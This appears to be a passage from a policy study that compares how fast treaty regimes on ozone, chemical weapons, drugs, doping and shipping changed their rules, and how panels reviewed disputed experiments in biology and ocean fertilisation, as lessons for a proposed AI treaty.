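The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties can make deeper or earlier cuts in a chemical it already covers by adopting an adjustment. Article 2 of the protocol requires six months' notice of a proposal and every effort at consensus, but allows a two-thirds majority to decide as a last resort. The adjustment takes effect six months after the United Nations notifies the parties, and it binds all of them without ratification, including any that voted against it. To cover a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

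At first, the two-thirds majority had to include countries responsible for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which protected the big industrial economies. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. The parties have always eventually reached consensus, so nobody knows how a defeated minority would behave. But a government that expects to lose a vote has more reason to compromise than one with a veto.

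In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In March 1988 a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. At a meeting in London on 29 June 1990, the parties adopted an adjustment to end most use of CFCs by 2000, with ten more years for developing countries. It took effect eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The same meeting adopted an amendment that added other chemicals, including two common solvents. The amendment took effect in August 1992, 25 months after the meeting, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

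Even the adjustment came three years after the NASA panel's report. The protocol did not enter into force until January 1989, the parties needed scientific assessments before they could adjust anything, and manufacturers had to show that they could make substitutes. The next adjustment was quicker. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the parties adopted it in November 1992, and it took effect the following September, bringing the end of CFCs forward to 1996.

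An AI treaty with these procedures could lower its compute threshold within a year of a proposal if a meeting was due. Restricting a kind of research its drafters had not foreseen would take much longer, unless the treaty also let the parties add to the list of restricted research by adjustment.

The parties also rule on individual requests. Developed countries had to phase out methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, by 2005. But a government can ask for a critical-use exemption if its growers have no workable alternative and losing the gas would seriously disrupt a market. Governments normally apply in January. A committee of specialists reads the applications, asks for missing data and recommends a tonnage, and the parties decide at their annual meeting, usually in November. The case lag is about ten months, and the exemption usually covers the next year or the one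 after. In an emergency, such as a pest outbreak, a government may use up to 20 tonnes without waiting for a decision and account for it afterwards.

In the first large round, in November 2003, the parties could not agree on the requests, the largest by far being the American one, and had to hold an extra meeting the following March. They exempted about 16,000 tonnes for 2005. Critics saw a loophole, but the committee kept pressing applicants about alternatives, and by the early 2020s the yearly total had fallen to a few dozen tonnes. Ten months would be far too long for the university group with the cheaper training method to wait. The committee also had an easier job than an AI panel would, since growers could run a field trial to test whether strawberries did as well without the gas. But an AI panel could usefully adopt the committee's practice of granting less as the evidence changed.

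### Nerve agents: from an attack to a longer list

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids anyone to use a chemical's toxicity as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists that chemical. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The treaty's three lists, or schedules, serve the narrower purpose of identifying which chemicals governments must declare to the OPCW and open to inspection. The schedules did not change from April 1997, when the treaty took effect, until June 2020.

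On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) did not cover it in its schedules of chemicals. The change that added Novichoks to the schedules took effect 826 days after the attack, counting from the dates in Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) and the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

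| Stage | Ended on | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the attack to a formal proposal | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| To the Executive Council's recommendation | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| To approval by the Conference | 27 November 2019 | 317 |
| To official notice of the approval | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| To entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

(Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, date the proposal to 25 October, but the earlier date fits the Council's 90-day deadline exactly.)

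The scientific review took up little of the first seven months. In OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018), dated 2 May, the Director-General announced that he had asked the Scientific Advisory Board for a report, and the board delivered it by 3 July. The board found almost no technical data on the chemicals and no established peaceful use for them, and it suggested that governments consider changing the schedules. Guatemala had already raised the idea in April, and Russia had wanted the Director-General to draft a change, but only a party to the treaty can propose one. Kelle thinks the delegates who called for action did not fully appreciate this. No government filed a proposal until October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands did.

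By mid-2019 there were two rival proposals, and several governments suggested that the board's scientists work out a compromise. This was impossible for the same reason as before (OPCW, 2019).

Objections from two governments caused the longest delay. Russia objected to the Council's recommendation on 9 April 2019, a few days before the deadline. Burundi objected on the same day to the Council's rejection of a Russian proposal, and both matters went to the Conference in November. Without the objections, the first change would have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did. The objections also led to a longer list. Russia dropped the part of its proposal that the OPCW's staff thought did not belong on the strictest schedule, and the Conference adopted the rest together with the original proposal. The additions included a second class of nerve agents, which the United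 States had studied during the Cold War. The Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, so Russia probably could not have defeated the change.

The lag is far longer if we count from the 1990s, by which time Western governments knew about the Novichoks. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, those governments kept the agents off the original schedules because a public entry could have exposed their sources and told other countries about a new class of nerve agent. A former Soviet chemist published the structures in a book about ten years before the Salisbury attack. The advisory board looked into the matter in 2011 but could not verify anything. A body that kept a public list of dangerous AI methods would face the same problem, because each entry would alert inspectors to a method but also advertise it.

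The new entries also had gaps. In August 2020, about ten weeks after they took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several of them but was on no schedule. That April, Costanzi and Koblentz had urged the parties to list whole families of chemicals, because one of the new entries covered only a single compound. The poisoning was illegal under the general-purpose criterion, but nobody had a duty to declare the chemical. Even a listed nerve agent doesn't have to be declared by a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of it a year for research or medicine, and a few milligrams can kill. An AI treaty that exempts small experiments would have a similar gap.

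The advisory board has since studied how AI affects the ban on chemical weapons. Its working group started in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025), and its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), appeared in March 2026. Fifteen months is reasonable for a survey of a new subject, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, it would have fallen about fourfold in that time.

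### Drugs: 110 new substances and three new controls

Two treaties list most of the drugs that countries must control. The 1961 convention covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, and the 1971 convention covers most other drugs that act on the mind. An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews the evidence on a substance and recommends whether to list it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 elected member states, then votes, usually in March. A simple majority is enough under the 1961 convention, while the 1971 convention requires two thirds of all the members.

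This delegates considerable power, since 53 governments decide for more than 180. No country has to ratify the result. Under the 1961 convention a party must apply a decision as soon as it receives notice, and under the 1971 convention it has 180 days. The commission can also settle questions that would never pass by consensus, as it did in December 2020 when it took cannabis off the strictest schedule by 27 votes to 25.

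In March 2026 the commission added two nitazenes, which are strong synthetic opioids, and a synthetic cannabinoid called MDMB-FUBINACA. The WHO committee had met in October 2025, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS [new psychoactive substances] for scheduling* (2026). The controls on the nitazenes took effect on 29 May 2026, seven months after the committee met, and the control on the cannabinoid took effect on 25 November.

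Most of the delay came earlier. Laboratories first reported the three substances in 2023, 2021 and 2015, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). Control of the cannabinoid took eleven years, but UNODC counted only five detections of it in 2023 and eighteen in 2024. The experts concentrate on substances that are harmful, widespread and persistent, and they cannot tell in a substance's first year whether it will persist.

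Even so, the list is falling behind. UNODC (2026) announced that countries had reported 1,525 new substances to it by August 2026, 110 of them for the first time in its latest reporting period. The commission's three decisions that year amount to about one for every 37 newly reported substances. According to UNODC, a new substance stays on a national market for less than two years on average. Even the quickest of the three controls came more than two years after the first report, so the typical substance has disappeared, and its sellers have moved on to another, before it can be controlled.

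Listing a whole chemical class is the obvious remedy, but it can only cover relatives of known drugs, and producers have good reason to leave a class once it is illegal. China listed nitazenes as a class in July 2025. Laboratories then found more orphines, another group of strong opioids, which UNODC takes as a sign that the market was shifting. The timing may be partly a coincidence, since the most common orphine had been spreading since 2024.

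Britain went further in 2016 and banned the supply of almost anything that affects the mind, apart from exceptions such as alcohol, coffee and medicines. Shops stopped selling the new drugs openly, but street dealers took over some of the trade. People also argued over whether the law covered "poppers", which act mainly on blood vessels. Producers could not escape this ban by changing a molecule, but catching people who broke it was still difficult.

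The 1961 convention also gives the commission an emergency power to order provisional control of a substance while the WHO is still studying it, but the commission has rarely, if ever, used this power.

### Doping: a new list every January

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private foundation run jointly by governments and sports organisations, not a treaty body, but its Prohibited List is an annex to a 2005 UNESCO convention that most of the world's governments have joined. Each spring, WADA's experts circulate a draft of the next list for sports bodies and governments to comment on. The executive committee approves the final version in September, and it applies to athletes from 1 January.

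UNESCO's procedure for updating the annex makes changes unusually hard to block. After WADA changes the list, UNESCO notifies the parties, who have 45 days to object. The change fails only if two thirds of them object. Otherwise it takes effect 45 days after a second notice, except in countries that have said they do not accept it.

WADA took only a year to go from monitoring meldonium, a Latvian heart drug, to banning it. It began checking samples in January 2015 to see how many athletes took the drug, its executive committee voted for a ban in September, and the ban took effect on 1 January 2016. Within a few months well over a hundred athletes had tested positive, including the tennis player Maria Sharapova. Many said they had stopped taking the drug before January, and WADA did not have good data on how long traces stay in the body. In April it told sports bodies that they could treat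 some athletes with low concentrations as blameless. WADA had made the rule before it had the science to apply it fairly, and an AI body that changed its limits in a hurry could easily do the same.

Since 2011 the list has also banned any drug that no government health authority has approved for people. This covers designer drugs from the day they are invented. It did not cover meldonium, because doctors in Latvia and Russia could prescribe it. Other parts of the list extend to substances similar in structure or effect to the ones they name. Similar wording already existed in 2003, when an American laboratory identified a steroid designed to escape the tests. No list named the steroid, but sports bodies suspended athletes who had taken it and did not have to change a rule first. The authorities had learned of the steroid only because a coach had sent them a used syringe.

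Exemptions are quick too. An athlete who needs a banned medicine applies to a panel of at least three doctors, who under WADA's standard should normally decide within 21 days of receiving a complete application. That is close to the two or three weeks that the university group might wait under a well-run AI panel. But the doctors can draw on the patient's records and decades of experience with the medicine, and they don't have to predict what strangers might do with it.

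### Shipping: tacit acceptance and its limits

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) maintains the rules for merchant ships. In its early years, an amendment usually took effect only when two thirds of a convention's parties had formally accepted it. IMO adopted six sets of amendments to its 1960 safety convention between 1966 and 1973, and none ever received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

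The 1974 version of the convention introduced tacit acceptance. Two thirds of the governments voting in IMO's safety committee can adopt a technical amendment. It takes effect on a set date, normally two years later and never less than one, unless more than a third of the governments object, or governments whose merchant fleets make up half of the world's shipping tonnage do. IMO now usually brings amendments into force within 18 to 24 months.

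IMO's pollution convention works in much the same way. In 1992 IMO decided to require double hulls on oil tankers but gave older ships many years to comply. After the *Erika*, a single-hull tanker, broke up off France in December 1999, IMO shortened the timetable in April 2001. The change took effect on 1 September 2002, according to the European Union (2004). (IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* gives the year as 2003, which is probably a mistake.) Less than three months later, the *Prestige*, a 26-year-old single-hull tanker that the new timetable still allowed to sail, sank off Spain.

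According to Steamship Mutual's *Single Hull Tanker Phase Out* (2003), the European Union's fifteen members went back to IMO in April 2003. They also passed stricter rules of their own. IMO adopted a faster timetable that December, and it took effect on 5 April 2005. The whole lag was about 28 months, and the last sixteen came after governments had decided what to do. Shipowners needed some of that time to order new ships, whereas a laboratory needs much less time to stop a training run.

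IMO has had much less success with its climate rules. In 2023 its members set a goal of net-zero emissions from shipping by about 2050, and in April 2025 they approved draft rules that included a charge on emissions. The United States, Saudi Arabia and several others opposed the charge, and that October the members voted to put off adoption for a year. At the start of December 2026 they put it off again without voting on the rules. They are now working on a new text that would take effect in 2029 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

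Most countries supported the basic design of the Net-Zero Framework, and only a handful held it up, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). IMO's Secretary-General defended the decision not to force a vote, saying the organisation would need the losing side's help to write the detailed guidelines. Some delegations argued that the pollution convention's rules on air emissions did not allow compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Tacit acceptance could not help, because it begins only after governments have adopted a measure.

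### What made some changes faster than others

| Change | Enough to block it | Trigger to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Whole lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster end to CFCs (adjustment, 1990) | More than a third of the parties voting | 27 months | 8 months | 3 years |
| New ozone-destroying chemicals (amendment, 1990) | The same, or fewer than 20 ratifications | 27 months | 25 months | 4 years 5 months |
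| Novichoks | One party to delay it, more than a third to defeat it | 21 months | 6 months | 27 months |
| The newer nitazene | Half of the commission's votes | 2 to 3 years | Under 3 months | 2½ to 3½ years |
| Meldonium | WADA's own committee, or two thirds of UNESCO's parties | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Tanker rules after the *Prestige* | A third of the parties, or half of the world's tonnage | 12 months | 16 months | 28 months |

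Delegated power and tacit acceptance mostly shorten the wait after adoption. The only change in the table that needed ratification took 25 months to enter into force, and the others took between three and sixteen months. But in most of the cases, more time passed before adoption, while people collected evidence, drafted a proposal or argued about it, and tacit acceptance does not shorten that period.

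A regular timetable seems to help more. WADA's experts start work on a new list every year, whether or not anybody has complained, and they write the draft themselves. The OPCW's experts could not write a draft, and seven months passed before a government did. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues should avoid that kind of delay, because its technical body can propose changes without waiting for a government.

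Majority voting made less difference to speed than one might expect. The ozone parties could outvote a minority but never did, and IMO's members could adopt the climate charge by a two-thirds majority but were reluctant to use that rule. The drug commission is the exception, since it settled even a question as divisive as cannabis by a margin of two votes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus, took four years to repair its control on hacking tools. Consensus alone cannot explain the delay, since the chemical convention's parties reached consensus in about two years despite accusing each other of murder.

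Agreement on the goal probably matters most to how quickly rules change. IMO used similar procedures for tankers and for the climate charge. Governments all wanted to prevent oil spills, so they argued about dates and costs, but they disagree about whether the climate charge should exist at all. An AI treaty could be in either position. If the United States and China both believed that a particular kind of model could kill everybody, they would argue about what numbers to put in the rules. If one of them decided that the danger was exaggerated, or that it was about to win the AI race, even a very efficient amendment procedure would not help.

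Catch-all wording can make a long delay in updating a list fairly harmless. The Novichok attack was already illegal when it happened, 27 months before the new list took effect, and new designer steroids are banned before anyone makes them. The chemical weapons clause depends on purpose, which people can often judge only after somebody has been hurt, while the doping clause depends on approval, which an official can look up. That makes the doping clause a better model for AI research, and the whitelist of training techniques in the draft by Scher and colleagues already resembles it. The whitelist would also ban harmless new techniques along with dangerous ones, as WADA's clause does with new drugs.

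Without a catch-all, most of these lags would be too long for a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of 3 a year, it would fall threefold during the meldonium lag, about twelvefold during the Novichok lag and 27-fold during the first ozone lag. A tenfold margin would be enough only for the meldonium lag. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 10 a year, even WADA's meldonium lag would use up the whole margin. A discovery like the transformer could leave a margin of only a few months, which is shorter than any of these lags.

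The comparison is rough. It uses individual cases chosen because they ended in a dated new rule, and it leaves out failed attempts, which have no lag to measure. The starting dates are also partly a matter of judgement. For example, WADA's lag is measured from when it began to monitor meldonium, although athletes had already been taking the drug for years.

The lags may also be longer than governments needed. The ozone layer thins over decades, so delegates could break for the summer without endangering the treaty. Governments can move faster when they are frightened. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, they negotiated a convention on giving early warning of nuclear accidents, adopted it in September and brought it into force in October. However, the convention committed them to share information, which did not require any of them to give up something valuable.

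An AI council of two governments would avoid much of the delay that comes from consulting more than a hundred. But neither government could outvote the other, so one that objected would have less reason to give way. The prospect of being outvoted helped to settle the Novichok dispute. Russia knew that the other parties could outvote it in November, and it dropped its weakest demand in September.

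## What happened when panels reviewed disputed experiments

The ozone parties rule on requests from farmers, but other panels have ruled on scientific experiments that some people thought could cause a disaster. The best records come from genetic engineering, bird flu, smallpox and ocean fertilisation. Only the smallpox committee is an international body that examines individual experiments. The other panels mostly worked inside one government, so a treaty body would probably be slower.

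### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one species and insert it into another. They called the result recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus could escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to pause some of this work. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide how to resume it.

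The Asilomar Conference concluded in its summary statement that most experiments should go ahead behind suitable barriers. It sorted experiments into four levels of risk. The lowest level required little more than white coats and a ban on eating, drinking and smoking, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. The participants also planned to use bacteria too weak to survive outdoors, and they postponed a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any existing laboratory, such as copying the genes for toxins. They expected the rules to start strict and change with the evidence, because estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly starting to use the same techniques to make weapons.

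The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. The committee drafted guidelines, which NIH issued in the summer of 1976, two years after the call for a pause. The guidelines prohibited five kinds of experiment and set conditions for others. The committee advised on individual proposals, and NIH's director formally made the decisions. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), the plan was for a third of the members to be outsiders, such as ethicists, theologians and university presidents. In later years the committee had up to 21 members, most of them scientists.

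The guidelines were never law, but researchers followed them because an institution that broke them could lose its NIH funding. From 1978 the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at a funded institution, whoever paid for it. Members of Congress proposed laws that would have covered private companies, but none passed. In 1988 GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA work had voluntarily registered a safety committee with NIH.

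Every funded institution had to have a safety committee, and NIH gradually handed these committees the review of routine work. About four fifths of all studies used one laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which writes briefings for Congress, recorded that from early 1980 many researchers using this strain had to notify only their local committee. In July 1981 the national committee voted to exempt work with that strain and a few others. Seven years after the call for a pause, that committee no longer reviewed most experiments. No experiment had harmed anyone, and Talbot, an NIH official, still described the risks as hypothetical.

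The committee still reviewed the unusual proposals. In September 1982, two Berkeley scientists, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, applied to spray crops with bacteria they had altered to protect plants from frost. Releasing such organisms outdoors was one of the five prohibited kinds of experiment, but since 1978 the director had been able to grant exceptions. The committee first backed the proposal by only seven votes to five, and the director asked for more work. The scientists cut the test sites from six to one, and the committee approved the new plan by nineteen votes to none. The director agreed on 1 June 1983, eight and a half months after the scientists applied.

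Environmental groups sued that September, and a judge stopped the experiment a week before it was due to start. The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld that decision in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), holding that NIH had not properly examined what the bacteria might do to the environment. A congressional subcommittee had already reported that the advisory committee lacked the expertise to judge such effects. The director had suggested in 1978 that the committee write clearer standards for exceptions, but it never did. The altered bacteria did not reach a field until April 1987, more than four and a half years after the application. A faster panel would have saved months at most, while one with written criteria and an ecologist's help might have saved years.

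### Gene therapy and the end of the committee

By the early 1980s the committee needed new work, and it took up proposals to put altered genes into people. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already shown why someone might want to review them. In 1980 he tried the procedure on patients in Italy and Israel to avoid the committee. NIH barred him from funding, and officials censured him for misleading the foreign regulators.

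By the time the proposals came, the committee had prepared guidance with more than 100 questions for applicants. It approved the first proposal in 1988, after a delay that the applicants partly caused. According to the Institute of Medicine, they were reluctant to hand over safety data because they feared it would hurt their chances of publishing. The university group with the cheaper training method would have the same worry about publishing.

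In the early 1990s many similar proposals arrived at once and strained the process. In 1993 NIH began to allow written reviews of single-patient proposals between the committee's quarterly meetings (Federal Register, 1996). In 1995 NIH agreed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already had to approve these trials, should take the lead. NIH proposed abolishing the committee in 1996. After public objections it kept the committee but took away its role in approving proposals.

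From then on the committee could only advise. Its members read each proposal, decided whether to debate it in public, and told the researcher within 15 days. They debated every proposal in 1992, 37 per cent in 2002 and 20 per cent in 2012. The FDA was receiving 40 to 60 gene therapy applications a year, so by 2012 the committee was probably debating about ten a year. Local committees and the FDA still often relied on its views.

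Researchers were less consistent in following the rules for reporting problems. After a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, officials found that many researchers had been reporting serious side effects to the FDA but not to NIH.

Finch and Gostin (2026), in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, describe the committee's last years. After a rule change in 2016, it reviewed about 1 per cent of proposals, and NIH ended the reviews in 2019. A successor panel discussed new technologies in general until NIH closed it in 2025. In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would cover natural disease agents as well as altered ones and would still depend on local committees.

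### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. NIH had helped pay for both projects. Nobody had asked a national panel about the danger before the work began.

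That autumn the American government sent the two papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of about two dozen experts in biology, medicine, security and law. The board could only advise, and in December 2011 it recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never before asked a journal to withhold results. In 2005 it had unanimously supported publishing a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus.

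The plan required a system for giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, and none existed. Participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012, mostly flu experts, favoured publishing in full. In late March the board met again, read revised versions of the papers and heard confidential briefings. Fouchier's new version made clearer that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board then reversed its position of just over three months earlier, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by twelve votes to six.

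The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April. Both papers were in print by the end of June, about ten months after submission.

This is an awkward precedent for a panel that is lenient about research plans and strict about publication. By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. An AI panel would have some advantages, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a secure channel for dangerous discoveries and would make publishing prohibited research illegal. The panel would still face authors who had finished their work and expected to publish it.

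### American rules on dangerous viruses since 2014

The advisory board went almost two years without meeting after November 2012, and in the summer of 2014 NIH replaced eleven of its members. That October the government paused funding for experiments that might make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exceptions.

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when a new framework required a group of federal officials to review the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. By early 2023 the group had reviewed only about three. It let Fouchier and Kawaoka resume their work, with conditions, but the government did not name the reviewers or publish their reasons. Outsiders could not tell whether the number was small because few scientists proposed such work or because the funding agency, which chose the cases, rarely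 thought a project qualified for review.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended funding for research that might be dangerous. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

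The United States Government (2026) now refuses to fund any experiment with a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. One of the seven is reviving an extinct agent, so the government would no longer fund the kind of work behind the 1918 flu paper that its advisers had wanted published.

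Work that merely could have such a result needs a review. The scientist must declare it, and a committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution weighs the risks and benefits. A single national body then has 90 days to advise the funding agency, or 30 in urgent cases. Its members include experts in biology, ethics, law enforcement and national security, and it must publish their names. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work is harmless. An AI panel could use similar audits to find dangerous projects whose researchers never asked for a ruling.

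Under the policy, research has the potential for a dangerous result if relevant experts would expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but very unlikely. A similar definition would help an AI panel decide what "materially" means, though the panel would still need experts who roughly agreed on the odds.

The early signs are not encouraging. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University expects it to scare people away from all infectious disease research. Officials had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The scientists on those projects are in much the same position as the heart laboratory.

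The paused projects must wait for both the new review body and the rules for applying the policy, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The body was due by 18 October 2026. If it started on time and used its full 90 days, a project paused in June 2025 would get its answer in January 2027, after 19 months. At a threefold drop each year, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall nearly sixfold in that time.

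Purely computational work is mostly exempt, unless it involves a country or organisation on a government list. A scientist may therefore design a dangerous virus with an AI model, but needs a review before using federal money to make it. The White House has promised to set up a group to monitor this area.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or gave them up, until only two, in Atlanta and at Koltsovo in Siberia, were authorised to hold the virus. WHO's member states planned to destroy these stocks, but in 1999 they agreed to keep them for a limited research programme and asked for a committee to oversee it.

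The committee has members from every WHO region and takes advice from outside scientists. Its job is to oversee all research with live smallpox virus, safety inspections of the two laboratories, and the distribution of the virus's DNA to other researchers. A scientific subcommittee examines each proposal, and the full committee meets about once a year and reports to the World Health Assembly, where all member states vote. Only two laboratories may do the work, so there can be few proposals. According to WHO, every live-virus proposal the subcommittee approved for 2013–14 was to extend an existing project.

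The most disputed proposal came in 2004. Scientists wanted to give the smallpox virus a gene that would make it glow green, so that machines could quickly detect whether a drug had stopped it from growing. Nobody had ever had permission to engineer the virus. The committee voted in favour that November (Walgate, *Gene manipulation for variola?*). It also recommended letting laboratories elsewhere work with pieces of up to a fifth of the virus's genome. *7 recommendations on smallpox* (Miller) reported that some researchers objected to parts of the package. The committee's vote was not final, and its recommendations were open to challenge for six months, until the World Health Assembly took them up the following May.

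The committee seems never to have publicly refused an important project, though it has narrowed the programme. By 2019 it saw no need for live virus in developing safer vaccines, beyond studies it had already approved. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, cites this finding to argue for destroying the stocks. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee still advises keeping them for other research, the Assembly agreed in 2024, and another review is due by 2029.

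Russia and the United States have accepted this arrangement for a quarter of a century, which is the most encouraging fact for a treaty body. The committee met in Geneva as recently as November 2024, when relations between the two countries were terrible. But they have had to give up little. Both wanted to keep their stocks, the committee mostly lets them do the research they propose, and each gets some assurance from the inspections of the other's laboratory. An AI panel would have to tell similarly powerful countries to give up work they wanted to do.

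Control of the virus is also weaker than it looks, because old samples can be overlooked and anyone who can make a virus from its sequence doesn't need a sample from Atlanta. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at NIH found six forgotten vials of smallpox, and the virus in two of them could still grow. More worryingly, a Canadian team told the committee in 2016 that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post, for about $100,000. The committee had no authority over that experiment because horsepox is not smallpox. According to WHO, the committee noted at its 2021 meeting that one country had rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its published sequence before reporting any cases.

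### Iron in the Southern Ocean

Parts of the ocean have too little iron for plankton to grow well. Adding iron can start a bloom, which takes carbon dioxide out of the water. If the dead plankton sink far enough, the carbon stays down for a long time. Several companies hoped to sell this as a remedy for climate change. Critics feared it would damage marine life and that nobody could check the results.

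The London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to replace it, govern dumping at sea. In October 2008 their parties resolved that countries should not allow ocean fertilisation except for "legitimate scientific research", but they had not yet worked out how to decide which research qualified.

In January 2009 a German research ship left Cape Town with German and Indian scientists aboard. They planned to add several tonnes of dissolved iron to about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean in an experiment called LOHAFEX. Campaigners protested that this broke international agreements, and Germany's environment ministry wanted to stop it. The research ministry, which was responsible for the institute running the ship, suspended the experiment on 13 January and asked outside scientists and lawyers for their opinions while the ship kept sailing. On 26 January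 the research ministry approved the experiment over the environment ministry's objections.

The review took thirteen days, which is about what an AI panel could aim for, and the delay did little to set the scientists back. But the panel was improvised, its members answered to the ministry that was paying for the work, and two ministries of the same government read the same resolution differently. The experiment did no known lasting harm. Its results discouraged the companies, because small animals ate much of the plankton and little extra carbon sank.

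The parties finished their framework for assessing whether research is legitimate in October 2010. A government first asks whether a proposal is scientific, for instance whether it will undergo peer review and whether anyone hopes to profit directly. It then examines the likely effects on the environment. The framework is not binding and has no international panel, so each government judges its own scientists. In 2012 a company owned by an Indigenous village in western Canada spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific without any such assessment. The company hoped to revive salmon fishing and sell carbon credits.

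The parties responded with a binding amendment in October 2013. It would prohibit listed kinds of marine geoengineering unless a government issued a permit under the assessment rules, and only ocean fertilisation for research could get one. Governments would have to consider any advice from independent international experts, according to PortNews (2013), but could reject it. Two thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before it takes effect, which meant 29 of the 43 parties at the time. The number has risen as more countries have joined.

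The United Kingdom was the first to accept the amendment, in 2016, and only a handful of others have followed. At their 2025 meetings the parties were still drawing up a plan to increase the number of acceptances, according to IMO, which hosts the two treaties. The London Protocol (2013) resolution confirms that the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 continue to apply until the amendment takes effect. The assessment framework took two years to write, and after thirteen years governments have still not made it binding.

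### Speed, consistency and refusals

| Panel | Cases | Time for an answer | Effect of a ruling | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA committee | More than 1,000 gene therapy proposals by 2013, besides earlier laboratory work | 15 days to sort a proposal in later years; 8½ months for the frost bacteria | Advice to NIH, which controlled funding; no approval role after 1996 | Rare for single proposals |
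| Biosecurity board | Two flu papers in 2011–12 | About two months | Advice only | One, partial and later reversed |
| 2017 framework | About three by early 2023 | Not published | Advice to the funding agency | None known |
| Smallpox committee | A few, from two laboratories | Yearly meetings, then the Assembly | Permission to use the virus | None known for an important project |
| LOHAFEX reviewers | One | 13 days | Advice to the ministry in charge | None |

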